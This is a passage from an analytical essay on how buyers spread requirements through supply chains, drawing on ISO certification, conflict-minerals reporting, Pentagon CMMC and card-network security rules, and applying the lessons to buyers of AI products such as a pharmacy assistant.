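Plants that complied tended to depend on the car industry. The predicted probability of certification was 30% for plants that assembled parts for particular car models, compared with 23% for plants that made more general goods such as steel and paint. Plants with a larger share of customers outside car making were less likely to certify, presumably because they could sell elsewhere. The parent company's age made a bigger difference. The probability was 44% for plants whose parent was six years old or younger, compared with 25% for the others. A new company has no reputation, so a certificate is one of the few things it can show a buyer.

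Certification was also more common among American plants that had to report their toxic emissions publicly, had Japanese parent companies, or were already certified to QS 9000, the car makers' own quality standard. A young, specialised plant with all these characteristics had a 66% chance of holding a certificate, compared with 14% for a plant with the opposite characteristics.

By comparison, 62% of the plants held QS 9000, a quality standard that the same three car makers had imposed on the same suppliers. Suppliers had had longer to comply with it, since it dated from 1994. The car makers had also punished firms that missed earlier quality requirements, whereas Delmas and Montiel suspect that suppliers didn't believe the threats over ISO 14001. A car maker also loses much more when faulty brakes force a recall than when a supplier pollutes a river.

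If that last difference matters, buyers of AI products will press hardest on failures that hurt the buyer. A pharmacy has good reason to care about wrong doses, since its own customers would take them. An employer that buys software to screen job applications has less reason to ask whether it rejects good candidates unfairly, because the rejected candidates bear most of the harm and the employer may never find out.

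### Which conditions hold for AI products

Together, these studies suggest five conditions for buyer pressure to work, though none of them tested a complete list. The conditions hold to very different degrees in the market for AI products.

A supplier is more likely to comply when losing the buyer who is asking would do it serious harm. A software company that earns half its income from one bank, hospital group or national pharmacy group is in this position. If it sells to several hundred small pharmacies, losing any one of them would do it little harm. Small buyers could copy the car makers and send a joint letter through their trade association, but this would work only if enough of them were prepared to act on it. There are only a few frontier labs, but they are suppliers in this chain, so they don't have a buyer's leverage.

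A certificate that takes a year to obtain pays off for a supplier only if its clients keep ordering. Clients like the pharmacy pay for AI products by the month and can threaten to cancel at any time, but the threat weakens once they have trained their staff on the product and connected it to their own records, because leaving then costs them money as well. A client probably has most influence before it signs the first contract.

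Because ISO 9000 is a recognised standard, a buyer can ask for it in one line of a contract and the supplier knows what to do. AI companies already seem to have recognised standards for information security, judging by those documented in the AI Agent Index. But few of the products in the index had published safety results, so a client that wants evidence of safe answers may have to write its own questions. A software company could then receive a different questionnaire from each client, much as car makers once each sent their own auditors to suppliers. ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI, is an obvious candidate to replace these questionnaires. The history of ISO 14001 suggests that a new standard needs help from governments before firms begin to adopt it because other firms have.

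The buyer only has to look at an ISO certificate, but getting one is expensive for the supplier. Even $50,000, the low end of the old estimates, comes to more than $3,300 for each of the software company's fifteen employees. Those estimates come mostly from manufacturing in the 1990s, so a small software firm might pay less.

A car maker can't easily see what a distant supplier puts in the river, but a pharmacist can put 200 questions to an AI assistant and read the answers in a few days. The McGill audit showed that the API fees for such a test can be small. If the pharmacy has someone qualified to judge the answers, testing the product may be cheaper and more informative than asking for a certificate. The pharmacy would have to repeat the test, though, because a software company can change its model overnight, while a factory's production process may stay much the same over the three years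 of an ISO certificate. An audit would be more useful for checking whether the company monitors conversations or could handle an incident, since both are harder to check from outside.

Dependent suppliers certified to ISO 14001 because they had few other buyers. Firms had a more attractive reason to certify to ISO 9000, since they could show a certificate earned for one customer to all the others. Software is unusually well suited to this kind of reuse. If the company writes a set of test questions about medicines for its largest client, it can run the same questions for every pharmacy that uses the product, at almost no extra cost. An incident plan or a system for reviewing conversations can also serve every client. The savings are smaller when each client builds its own agent from a template, as HubSpot's customers do, because each agent has its own instructions and data and needs its own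 tests.

The chain of nine pharmacies is the closest parallel to the Brazilian firms that certified without exporting to Europe. It can't make demands of its own, but if a national group uses the same assistant and insists on testing, the nine shops also get a better-tested product. They benefit only as long as the software company keeps everyone on the same version. If the national group pays for a separate version with its own model and filters, the tests may not cover the assistant that the nine shops use.

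## Why requirements fade beyond the first tier of suppliers

The plants that the car makers told to get certified were first-tier suppliers, meaning they sold directly to the buyer. A second-tier supplier sells to a first-tier supplier, and a third-tier supplier sells to a second-tier one. A buyer usually has no contract with these more distant firms, so it asks each supplier to pass its requirements on to the next. Field studies and a decade of American reports on conflict minerals suggest that much of what buyers require does not reach the more distant firms.

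### How a requirement is supposed to travel

Suppose a phone brand wants to limit overtime in the factories that make its phones and their parts. It writes the limit into a code of conduct, which the company that assembles its circuit boards has to sign. The contract also contains a flow-down clause, which obliges the assembler to put the same limit on its own suppliers, such as the workshop that plates the connectors. The assembler checks the workshop by audit or questionnaire and reports the results to the brand. The workshop is supposed to do the same with its own suppliers. An article in Harvard Business Review (2020) calls the intended result a cascade.

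The assembler therefore has to obey the code in its own factory and enforce it on others. *Sustainability in multi-tier supply chains* (Wilhelm, Blome and colleagues, 2016) calls this the first-tier supplier's double agency role, and concludes that a buyer needs to give the supplier a separate incentive for each duty. The brand can send an auditor to the assembler's factory, but it has no part in the assembler's dealings with the workshop.

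The brand may not know that the workshop exists. *On the riskiness of lower-tier suppliers* (Villena and Gioia, 2018) cites a survey of 525 companies in 71 countries in which 73.5% of respondents did not know who their second- and third-tier suppliers were. First-tier suppliers often keep this information confidential. They have a commercial reason to, since a brand that knew the workshop's name could buy from it directly.

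Knowing the workshop's name gives the brand little power over it, because the brand may account for only a small fraction of its sales. The assembler has more power, but it has to pay for the audit, and plating will probably cost more if the workshop hires staff to reduce overtime. An assembler that does nothing is unlikely to face consequences. *Cascading Sustainability in Multi-tier Supply Chains* (Wilhelm and Villena, 2021) reports that the few brands that require suppliers to pass on their standards usually keep buying from suppliers that don't.

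### What happens in the factories

Even direct suppliers often fall short of a buyer's code. *Does monitoring improve labor standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2007) examined audits of more than 800 of Nike's suppliers in 51 countries between 1998 and 2005. Monitoring alone had achieved little, but conditions improved considerably where Nike also helped suppliers schedule their work better and raise their quality and efficiency. *Does Compliance Pay* (Distelhorst and Locke) reports that other studies of company-enforced codes found persistent, serious labour and environmental violations.

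Audit scores can also hide large differences. *Beyond Corporate Codes of Conduct* (Locke and Romis, 2006) compares two Mexican garment factories that supplied Nike under the same code and received similar scores. Working conditions differed significantly, which the paper attributes to how each factory organised its work and managed its staff. If a trained auditor can miss such a difference on site, a questionnaire that a first-tier supplier emails to a workshop is unlikely to reveal it.

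Wilhelm and Villena asked which first-tier suppliers pass requirements on. They worked with a large European electronics company with a good reputation for supplier standards, which they call Tronics. Of the 220 Chinese suppliers in its development programme, 134 answered a survey in 2018. These suppliers rated how far they tracked their own suppliers' environmental and safety performance, chose them using environmental or labour criteria, and audited them. The researchers combined the answers with audit records and Tronics' data on each supplier's certificates.

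Suppliers with more certified management systems (for quality, environment, and health and safety) did more to pass requirements on, as did those that had joined industry or campaign networks. But 27% had none of the three certificates, and 42.5% belonged to no network. The suppliers averaged 9.5 violations of Tronics' requirements at their last audit. Surprisingly, those with more violations were not significantly less likely to check their own suppliers.

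The effect of Tronics' buying power was less simple than the car makers' experience would suggest. Tronics' share of a supplier's output ranged from 1% to 90% and averaged 22%. Certificates and networks were associated with more checking of second-tier suppliers when Tronics bought a small share, but with less checking when it bought a very large one. Wilhelm and Villena suggest that capable suppliers resent a powerful customer who dictates to them. Among suppliers with many violations, by contrast, greater dependence on Tronics was associated with more checking, though this did not hold for critical violations, such as employing children or running machines without safeguards.

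Pressure from a buyer may therefore get a weak supplier to check its own suppliers, but more pressure on a capable one may achieve nothing. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the suppliers described their own practices and the study did not measure whether any second-tier factory improved. Tronics also trains its suppliers, so an average brand's suppliers probably pass on fewer requirements.

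Villena and Gioia studied three multinationals known for their environmental and labour programmes, nine of their first-tier suppliers and 22 lower-tier suppliers, conducting 165 interviews. Among the lower-tier suppliers they saw chronic overtime, staff turnover of up to 100%, open cases of harassment and highly polluting processes. Many of these firms handled these problems passively because they expected few consequences for inaction. They were often small, had little expertise and rarely attracted attention from journalists or campaigners.

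The multinationals' methods reached the lower tiers in only a few instances. Twenty-two firms are too few to estimate how common the problems are. Still, the buyers selected for the study were industry leaders, and requirements from less committed buyers are unlikely to reach further down the supply chain.

### Three handovers

A simple calculation shows how quickly small losses add up. Suppose that 80% of firms at each tier pass a requirement on effectively, meaning that they tell the next firm about it, check that firm and act on what they find. The figure is invented. After three handovers, the share of chains that still carry the requirement is:

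0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about 51%

Half the chains can lose the requirement even if no tier performs badly. For the requirement to remain in 80% of chains after three handovers, about 93% of firms at each tier would have to pass it on.

The calculation depends on the handovers being independent, meaning that a careful firm is no more likely than a careless one to have careful suppliers. But careful firms probably choose careful suppliers, which would concentrate the failures in fewer chains. If all the failures fell in the same chains, the requirements would survive in 80% of chains. If no chain had more than one failure, the 20% lost at each handover would add up to 60%, and the requirements would survive in only 40%. The true share is probably between 51% and 80%, as long as the rate at each handover stays at 80%.

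The share of firms that pass a requirement on to their own suppliers probably falls further down the chain, since firms there are often smaller and fewer people watch them. If the share were 80% at the first step, 60% at the second and 40% at the third, only about 19% of chains would still carry the requirement after all three.

Most products also depend on more than one supply chain. If a phone depends on ten separate chains, each with a 51.2% chance of being intact, the chance that all ten are intact is about 0.1%. The real chance is higher because the chains will share some suppliers, but the calculation shows why a company may have good information about most of its materials and still be unable to vouch for the whole product.

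### What has helped

Buyers can avoid some handovers through directed sourcing, which Wilhelm and Villena describe as a practice in which the buyer gives its first-tier suppliers a list of approved second-tier suppliers. Buyers have mostly used it to control cost and quality. The leading companies are likely to deal directly with a small group of critical second-tier suppliers and leave the rest to the first tier, since direct contact with thousands of distant firms would be impractical. Harvard Business School's *A More Sustainable Supply Chain* lists this direct approach among four that helped multinationals, alongside indirect, collective and global ones.

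Where a handover is unavoidable, the task has to be small enough for the supplier to manage. Chinese electronics suppliers have little money to spare for such work, so Wilhelm and Villena expect them to choose methods they already know, such as a scorecard with a few indicators or a request for an ISO 14001 certificate. This is a sensible start, although ISO 14001 sets no limits on pollution.

The Nike study is the best evidence for combining audits with practical help. A factory that plans its production badly will run late and need overtime, regardless of its code, so better scheduling removes part of the reason for the violation. Longer contracts should also help, since factories recover the cost of improvements, like that of certificates, only through repeat orders, but the evidence for this is thinner. The Tronics survey included questions about training and about rewards such as longer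 contracts and larger orders, but Wilhelm and Villena used the answers as control variables and did not set out to test their effect.

### Conflict minerals

A law can require a company to ask about its distant suppliers, but the company may get no answer. Section 1502 of the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 concerns tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. Armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo were financing themselves through these minerals, which are used in electronics and many other products. Since 2014, a resulting rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required companies to report on these minerals every year if they file reports with the SEC and need the minerals for their products.

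The company first makes a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry", usually by asking its suppliers. If it has reason to believe the minerals may have come from Congo or a neighbouring country, and may not be scrap or recycled, it has to investigate their source and the chain of firms that handled them.

In *Conflict Minerals* (2024), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, analysed a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 reports that companies filed in 2023. An estimated 94% of companies went on to the fuller investigation, and none of those in the sample could rule out the region as a source of their minerals. Of the companies that investigated, 62% could not determine where their minerals came from, 33% concluded that the minerals might have come from the region, and 5% gave no clear answer.

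This measure shows little sign of progress. The share that could not determine the origin was 67% in 2015, according to GAO (2016), and 53% in 2022, according to GAO's *Conflict Minerals*. The 2023 estimate was 62%, but its margin of error is up to ten points, so the rise may be noise. More companies now reach a preliminary finding in their first inquiry, 63% in 2023 compared with 49% in 2015. The law was written to find out whether the minerals had benefited armed groups, and about 97% of the companies that investigated in 2015 could not tell. In 2023, 15% said that they could, and all of them reported that no armed group had benefited.

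The 2024 report also describes how information gets lost. Nearly all companies send questionnaires to their suppliers, and most use the same industry template, so a lack of standard forms is not the main problem. But 43% of companies complained of incomplete or inaccurate answers, and 42% of those that surveyed their suppliers did not hear back from all of them. Some distributors refused to answer because they had not manufactured anything. Other suppliers listed the minerals in everything they sold, including products the company had never bought. One company may have to deal with about 1,000 suppliers, and some electronic components go back and forth between two or three factories before they move on.

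The best place to check is the smelter or refinery. Only a limited number of these plants process the minerals, so one audit can serve many buyers. An estimated 79% of companies used data from such audits. But the plants regard their sources as trade secrets. Some audit programmes publish only a combined list of countries for all the plants they cover, so a company can't use it to find out where its own tin came from. Some smelters have left the programmes, and some argue they don't need to take part because many of their direct customers are not subject to the SEC's rule.

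Audits of smelters also depend on what the smelters know about the mines. Some schemes tag bags of minerals from approved mines, but smugglers can get tags for minerals from elsewhere. The campaign group Global Witness reported in 2022 that the most widely used scheme had tagged minerals from unapproved mines, including some occupied by armed groups. Gold is even harder to trace.

Weak enforcement has probably made companies less thorough. In 2017 SEC staff issued guidance that some companies took to mean the agency would not penalise them. Only seven of the 1,017 companies submitted an independent audit in 2023. Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) reminded the law firm's clients that they must still report. The relief from enforcement of some due diligence provisions also remains in place. Some companies keep reporting mainly because they fear losing customers.

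GAO found no evidence that the SEC's conflict minerals disclosure rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo, and found an association between the rule and the spread of violence around small-scale gold mines. The SEC disputed parts of the analysis. Violence in the region has many causes, so whether it fell is a harsh test of a disclosure rule. The rule did encourage companies to track their minerals and made more people aware of the problem. But it required companies to describe their search for the minerals' origins, and a company could comply by reporting that it had found nothing.

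### From disclosure to due diligence

European laws require companies to act on what they find. France's 2017 duty of vigilance law requires very large companies to publish and carry out a plan for preventing serious harm to people and the environment. The plan must cover their subsidiaries, as well as suppliers and subcontractors with which they have an established commercial relationship. Anyone harmed because a company neglected this duty can sue it.

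A public authority enforces Germany's 2021 supply chain law and can impose fines. As passed, the law required companies to regularly analyze risks in their own operations and at their direct suppliers. For more distant suppliers, a company had to act only once it had "substantiated knowledge" of a possible violation. This spares companies from mapping thousands of distant suppliers. But the factories that Villena and Gioia visited rarely attracted outside attention, so problems there may never be reported and the duty to act may never begin.

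The EU adopted its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive in 2024 and began to cut it back before any company had to comply. In 2025 it postponed the deadlines. In February 2026 it published a second set of amendments, which reduced the number of companies covered and their obligations. The table draws on the amending directive and on *Omnibus I package*, a summary by the law firm Eubelius.

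| | As adopted in 2024 | After the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Employees needed for an EU company to be covered | More than 1,000 | More than 5,000 |
| Worldwide turnover, also needed | More than €450 million | More than €1.5 billion |
| Deadline for national laws | July 2026 | July 2028 |
| EU-wide rules on civil liability | Included | Removed |
| Climate transition plan | Required | Removed |

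Companies will have to comply from 26 July 2029, and national authorities will be able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Member states may adjust their due diligence laws to match the directive, particularly the rules on what size of company is covered, so the French and German laws could become narrower too.

The amended directive requires a company to start with a general survey of where harm is most likely, using information it can reasonably obtain and, as a rule, without sending suppliers questionnaires. The company then investigates the areas where harm is most likely and most severe, wherever they are in the chain. If the risks look equally serious in several areas, it may start with its direct partners. In principle, this fits the evidence better than a law that covers only the first tier, because it can lead a company to a dangerous third-tier factory. But the company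 must first suspect the factory, which may not appear in the information it already has.

These limits came partly from a worry that large companies would pass their duties on to small ones. For example, a large supermarket that has to look for forced labour in its supply chain might send its jam maker, a firm with 40 employees, a contract guaranteeing that no fruit grower uses forced labour. The jam maker signs because it needs the order, but it has no staff to visit orchards in three countries, so the growers' conditions stay the same. The supermarket can then show the contract to the authorities and blame the jam maker for any forced labour they find.

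The amendments reduce this pressure somewhat. A company may ask its partners only for information it needs, and may ask partners with fewer than 5,000 employees only when it can't reasonably get the information another way. The EU's separate rules on sustainability reporting also cap what large companies may demand from firms with 1,000 employees or fewer, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU rules limit ‘trickle-down’ reporting demands on supply chain*. These limits apply to requests for information, but a large buyer can still ask a small supplier to sign a guarantee.

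Protecting small firms from paperwork has a drawback, because these are the firms buyers know least about. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' conduct, calls the amendments a "massive rollback" but still regards the directive as a landmark. It is too early to tell how well the directive works.

### A chain of AI firms

Suppose the fifteen-person software company builds its pharmacy assistant on a model that another firm has fine-tuned for medical questions. The fine-tuner runs this version on a cloud host, which licensed the original model from a lab. A national pharmacy group wants assurance about the whole product, but it has a contract only with the software company. Its requirement has to pass from that company to the fine-tuner, then to the host, and then to the lab. At the invented rate of 80% per step, the requirement would reach the lab in about half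 of such chains.

The table shows what each firm would normally be able to see. Contracts and privacy settings can change the details.

| Firm | Can see for itself | Has to learn from others |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | The original training, its own safety tests | How the fine-tuner changed the model, what the product is for |
| Host | Traffic, filter settings, which version is running | Whether an answer about medicines is correct |
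| Fine-tuner | Its training examples, refusals before and after fine-tuning | The integrator's instructions, customers' complaints |
| Integrator | Its instructions, its database of leaflets, the conversations it stores | How others trained the model, changes to the host's filters |
| Pharmacy group | The finished answers, complaints, what customers did next | Which model, version and filters are behind the answers |

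The pharmacy group has a large advantage over a phone brand because it can find some faults by testing the finished product, without needing its suppliers to pass a requirement along. A pharmacist who tests the assistant can spot a wrong dose, but nobody can tell from a finished phone whether the tin in it paid for an armed group's weapons.

Other requirements do have to be passed along the supply chain. Testing the answers won't show whether the host keeps customers' messages for a month or for years. A few hundred questions also won't reliably show whether fine-tuning made the model easier to misuse, since pharmacists are unlikely to think of the right attacks. The fine-tuner could test for this, but it will probably do so only if the integrator asks and is prepared to switch suppliers. The host has to report a change of filter to the fine-tuner, which has to tell the integrator. If the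 fine-tuner doesn't, the integrator will keep selling a product whose old test results no longer apply.

Labs and large hosts resemble smelters in that there are few of them and many products depend on them. One good outside audit of a lab's safety tests could serve thousands of integrators, none of which could do such an audit itself. Labs might guard the details as trade secrets, as smelters do. An important difference is where the danger arises. With conflict minerals, the main danger arises at the mine, before the metal reaches the smelter, so a check at the smelter can catch it. In the pharmacy's case, much of the danger arises after the model has left the lab, so an audit of the lab would miss it.

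The pharmacy group could deal directly with a few critical second-tier suppliers, as some buyers do. It might ask the integrator to name the host and the fine-tuner in the contract, and ask both to notify the group directly before they change the model or its filters. It could also prefer an integrator that fine-tunes the model itself and rents it directly from the host. That would leave two handovers between the integrator and the lab. If each had an 80% chance of passing on the requirement, 64% of such chains would carry it. This arrangement would make the group depend more on the integrator's skill, which it should test before signing.

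## What security clauses in contracts achieved

Information security is probably the closest precedent for spreading AI safety practices by contract. It concerns software, which can change quickly, and buyers routinely write it into contracts with suppliers they can't monitor closely. Since 2017 the US Department of Defense has required suppliers that hold sensitive data to meet a detailed security standard, but for most of that time it relied on their own statements that they did. In July 2026 it suspended a plan that would have required many of them to get an outside assessment starting four months later.

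### One clause, 110 requirements

The Pentagon buys from about 200,000 companies, roughly three quarters of them small, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Some hold "controlled unclassified information", such as drawings of certain aircraft parts, which isn't secret but must not become public. A contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, obliges these companies to report cyber incidents and meet 110 requirements from NIST SP 800-171, a publication of the government's standards institute, on matters such as staff training, two-factor login and risk monitoring.

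An aircraft maker that sends such a drawing to a machine shop with twenty employees must pass the clause on, and the shop must then meet the same 110 requirements. A shop that supplies standard bolts and never sees a drawing doesn't have to meet them. The newer certification rules also depend on whether a subcontractor handles the information, so they don't automatically apply to every subcontractor, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) explains.

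For about eight years the Pentagon relied mainly on contractors' own reports of compliance. The department's inspector general found in 2019 that companies did not apply the requirements consistently. In 2022 the inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The sample was small, and the result doesn't show how serious the violations were, since a firm that met 109 of the 110 requirements would presumably also count as a violator.

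Since late 2020 many contractors have also had to give the Pentagon a score for their own security. A perfect score is 110, and each unmet requirement subtracts one, three or five points, so a score can be far below zero. A firm that submits a false score can owe a lot of money under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from firms that deceive it to get paid. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds.

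*Update on the CMMC Pause*, a blog post by the security company Hive Systems, reports that the defence firm MORSE Corp settled a case over false security certification for $4.6 million and Georgia Tech Research Corporation settled another for $875,000. It adds that firms are liable for false certification even if no one hacks them. MORSE had reported a security score of 104, but a consultant it hired later put the score at −142, according to the Justice Department. The scoring rules made that gap easy to demonstrate. The government would have had a much harder case if the contract had asked only for "good security".

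These settlements are few compared with the number of contractors, and self-reported scores still look unreliable. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported that in August 2026 contractors doubted their own scores even as those scores reached a record high. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) described a similar pattern in two industry surveys. Kiteworks and CyberSheath, the companies behind those surveys, sell security products or services to contractors and gain when contractors worry. But contractors have little reason to exaggerate doubts about their own honesty, so the finding deserves some weight.

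### The move to outside assessors

The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether companies were meeting requirements that already applied to them. Contractors found the first version complicated and expensive. The department announced a simpler one in 2021 and completed the rule in October 2024. The new version has three levels, which the table summarises from GAO's account.

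| Level | Information the firm handles | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The firm, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | An accredited outside organisation every three years if the information is defence-related, otherwise the firm |
| 3 | The most critical controlled information | 134 | Government assessors, every three years |

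Firms at every level must also affirm each year that they comply. The Pentagon began requiring self-assessments in contracts on 10 November 2025. It planned to add outside assessments at Level 2 in November 2026 and government assessments at Level 3 in November 2027, and to apply the rules to all relevant contracts from November 2028.

An outside assessor would read a firm's policies and technical records, interview employees and test some of the security measures. A firm without the required certificate could not win the contract. This was a more definite threat than the car makers' threat over ISO 14001.

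The Pentagon expected 35% of its suppliers to need an outside assessment at Level 2, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025). Applied to GAO's 200,000 companies, that is 70,000. Officials later spoke of more than 100,000, as reported in Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*. By December 2025 there were 92 approved assessment organisations. Even with the lower figure, and with the work spread evenly over three years, each would have had to complete:

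70,000 ÷ 3 ÷ 92 ≈ 254 assessments a year

That is about one every working day. Working alone, each of the country's 633 certified assessors would have had to handle about 37 assessments a year. The phased schedule left time to certify more assessors, but GAO found that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage. Officials intended to grant waivers if necessary, and GAO warned that too many would defeat the programme's purpose.

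The cost estimates vary widely because they cover different things. The Pentagon put a small company's first outside assessment at Level 2 at about $102,000, or $6,800 per employee for a fifteen-person firm. Roughly $31,000 of the total would go to the assessors and the rest to preparation, paperwork and staff time. The Small Business Administration estimated total costs of up to $594,000, including new systems, security staff and repairs to weak networks. For small businesses as a whole, the estimate was over $7 billion, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026).

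The Pentagon left the security measures out of its $102,000 figure because contractors had been required to have them since 2017. Some of the larger figure is for licences and monitoring that even a compliant firm would pay for every year. The rest is probably a fair measure of the work contractors had promised but not done.

In one respect the programme reached further down the supply chain than the Pentagon intended. CSIS reports that large contractors increasingly required Level 2 certification from small subcontractors whose work didn't involve controlled information, in case they needed to share some later. Requiring unnecessary certification costs a large contractor little because the subcontractor pays for it, whereas sharing controlled information with an uncertified subcontractor puts the contractor at risk. First-tier electronics suppliers, by contrast, had good reason to require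 too little.

### The suspension

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside assessments and all later phases. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wrote that CMMC was "structurally incompatible" with the need to bring in more suppliers quickly (quoted in Ramish and Prince, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, 2026). Officials told contracting staff to remove the outside assessments from open tenders and, eventually, from existing contracts. The 110 requirements, self-assessment and some checks by government assessors stayed in force, according to the official announcement (Department of War, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026).

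The Pentagon also asked industry for comments and received more than 1,100. Over half of the respondents supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Firms facing a large bill would probably welcome a delay, so their support is weak evidence about whether the assessments were worth their cost.

Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* reports that the trade outlet Federal News Network examined internal summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from the defence industry. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty over which information they had to protect. Some also named the price of outside assessments. After the suspension, firms that obey the clause still have most of these costs, while firms that ignore it avoid them and are now less likely to face an assessor.

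By late October a Pentagon task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). These included better marking of sensitive information, credit for work done under other security standards and a narrower restart of outside assessments. The department had approved none of them, and in July its officials had declined to rule out cancelling CMMC.

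Many contractors kept preparing anyway. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a survey by the assessment firm Redspin either had Level 2 certification or were still working towards it. Redspin's respondents are probably more committed to certification than the average supplier, but the result suggests that the prospect of an outside check can change behaviour.

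It is still unclear whether any of this made the data safer. Nine years after the requirements took effect, the Pentagon asked in its request for comments whether firms' self-assessments had improved their security or were "performed only for compliance purposes", according to the SBA Office of Advocacy.

### The card networks' version

Visa, Mastercard and other card networks use a similar chain of contracts, without a government buyer, to enforce the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), first published in 2004. A network has contracts with banks, and each bank has contracts with the merchants whose card payments it processes. If the pharmacy chain leaks its customers' card numbers, the network can fine the bank. The bank can then recover the money from the pharmacy or stop processing its card payments, which few shops would survive for long.

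The card networks require more proof from larger merchants. Under Visa's rules, a merchant with more than six million Visa payments a year normally needs a full annual on-site assessment, while a small shop usually fills in a self-assessment questionnaire. A small shop can also shorten the questionnaire by letting a payment company handle card numbers, so that the numbers never reach the shop's computers. Much of the improvement among small merchants may come from this arrangement, since they need to know very little about security to use it.

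Verizon, whose staff carry out PCI assessments, checked larger organisations between their annual assessments and found that the share still fully compliant rose from 11.1% in 2012 to 55.4% in 2016, fell to 27.9% in 2019 and recovered to 43.4% in 2020. These are Verizon's own clients and the mix changes from year to year, so the trend is hard to interpret. Still, in most of those years the majority had let at least one requirement lapse, even though they could be fined and were assessed every year.

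The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that compliance prevents breaches. Verizon reported in 2015 that none of the breached companies its investigators had examined over ten years had been fully compliant at the time. If compliance made no difference, we would expect some of them to have been compliant. But investigators tracing a breach will nearly always find a requirement that the company had broken, and nobody searches as hard at a company that has not been breached.

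The American retailer Target passed its PCI assessment in September 2013. Within three months, thieves had taken the details of about 40 million cards. They got into Target's network with a password stolen from a heating and refrigeration contractor, which had no obvious role in handling card data. Rules that apply to whichever firms hold the data, like the Pentagon's, can miss a supplier like this.

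### Questionnaires and SOC 2 reports

Most business software is sold without a common rulebook like the Pentagon's or the card networks'. A national pharmacy group that wants to buy the AI assistant would probably send the software company a security questionnaire, perhaps with a few hundred questions on passwords, backups and staff checks. Nobody checks the software company's answers, and it has to fill out another questionnaire for the next client.

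A SOC 2 report saves some of this work. An independent accounting firm examines the supplier's security measures against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers whether the measures are suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year. The supplier largely chooses which measures the auditor tests. The auditor then gives an opinion and lists any exceptions, but there is no pass mark.

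The supplier can also leave its own suppliers out of the report. The software company could exclude the cloud host and the lab, provided it names the services it relies on and states what it assumes they do. A buyer who reads only the auditor's conclusion could therefore mistakenly believe that the report covers the whole product.

Buyers accept the reports because a purchasing department can't inspect every supplier, and a report from an accounting firm is better than the supplier's word. A report also protects the employee who approved the purchase if something goes wrong later. These reasons hold even if the reports don't predict breaches, and there is little good public evidence that they do.

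Specific answers may predict incidents better than the overall report does. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to its security questionnaires with their later insurance claims. Companies that systematically switched off unneeded features and tightened settings were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. This correlation may not be causal, because companies that take such care are probably careful in other ways. The respondents also had an unusual reason to be honest, because a false answer could cost them their insurance payout.

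In 2026 an anonymous critic accused Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits, of supplying unreliable reports. According to the critic, Delve gave customers ready-made evidence, and auditors approved it with little checking. Delve denied this, saying that it only helps customers collect and organise evidence, and that independent auditors examine it and issue the reports.

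An anonymous accusation doesn't prove that Delve did anything wrong. But even if the reply to it is accurate, the buyer still depends on an auditor whom the supplier chose and paid, and a supplier in a hurry has a reason to prefer a lenient one. The Pentagon's assessors also have paying clients, but the programme's accreditation body authorises them, after government staff have tested the assessors' own security.

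### A pass mark for behaviour

Three features seem to have prompted firms to act, although none of these programmes tested them separately. The requirements had definite answers, as with MORSE's score. Firms that failed could lose contracts or the ability to accept card payments. Someone other than the supplier also checked compliance, or was about to.

Buyers of AI products could copy the last two features fairly easily, by refusing to sign and by testing the product themselves. Deciding what counts as passing those tests is harder. The McGill audit found attack success rates from 2% to 62% through the labs' APIs, and there is no agreed rule for which of those rates is acceptable in a shop, a school or a bank.

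Even a simple test of medicine questions needs a decision about numbers. Suppose the assistant answers 200 realistic questions without a dangerous mistake. A common rule of thumb gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with this result, at 95% confidence:

3 ÷ 200 = 1.5%

If customers ask 10,000 such questions a month, the assistant could give up to 150 dangerous answers, or 1.5%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, it would have to answer 3,000 questions without a dangerous answer. Someone must decide which limit is good enough and whether a wrong opening time counts as a failure.

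The security standards NIST SP 800-171 and PCI DSS list measures that experts believe will prevent break-ins, and an assessor checks whether those measures are in place. Neither standard sets an acceptable rate of break-ins. AI buyers could similarly ask whether a company tested the current version of its product before release, whether it repeated the tests after the lab changed the model, and whether a named person reads a sample of conversations each week. Such a list would be useful now, but a company could answer yes to everything and still sell an assistant that gives wrong doses. AI developers also have much less experience than security staff of which measures prevent failures.

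A fixed list of security requirements also goes out of date. The Pentagon still assesses firms against the 2020 version of NIST SP 800-171, which NIST replaced in May 2024. GAO reports that updating the assessors' training and exams could take up to a year once new rules are final. A set of test attacks written for 2020 models would be almost useless against an assistant sold today.

A pass mark would therefore be easiest to agree on for narrow products whose right answers change slowly. Pharmacists, for example, already agree on most safe doses, so their professional body could publish a method for testing AI assistants that answer questions about medicines, keep some of the test questions secret, and set a limit on dangerous answers.

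## AI clauses in corporate and government purchasing

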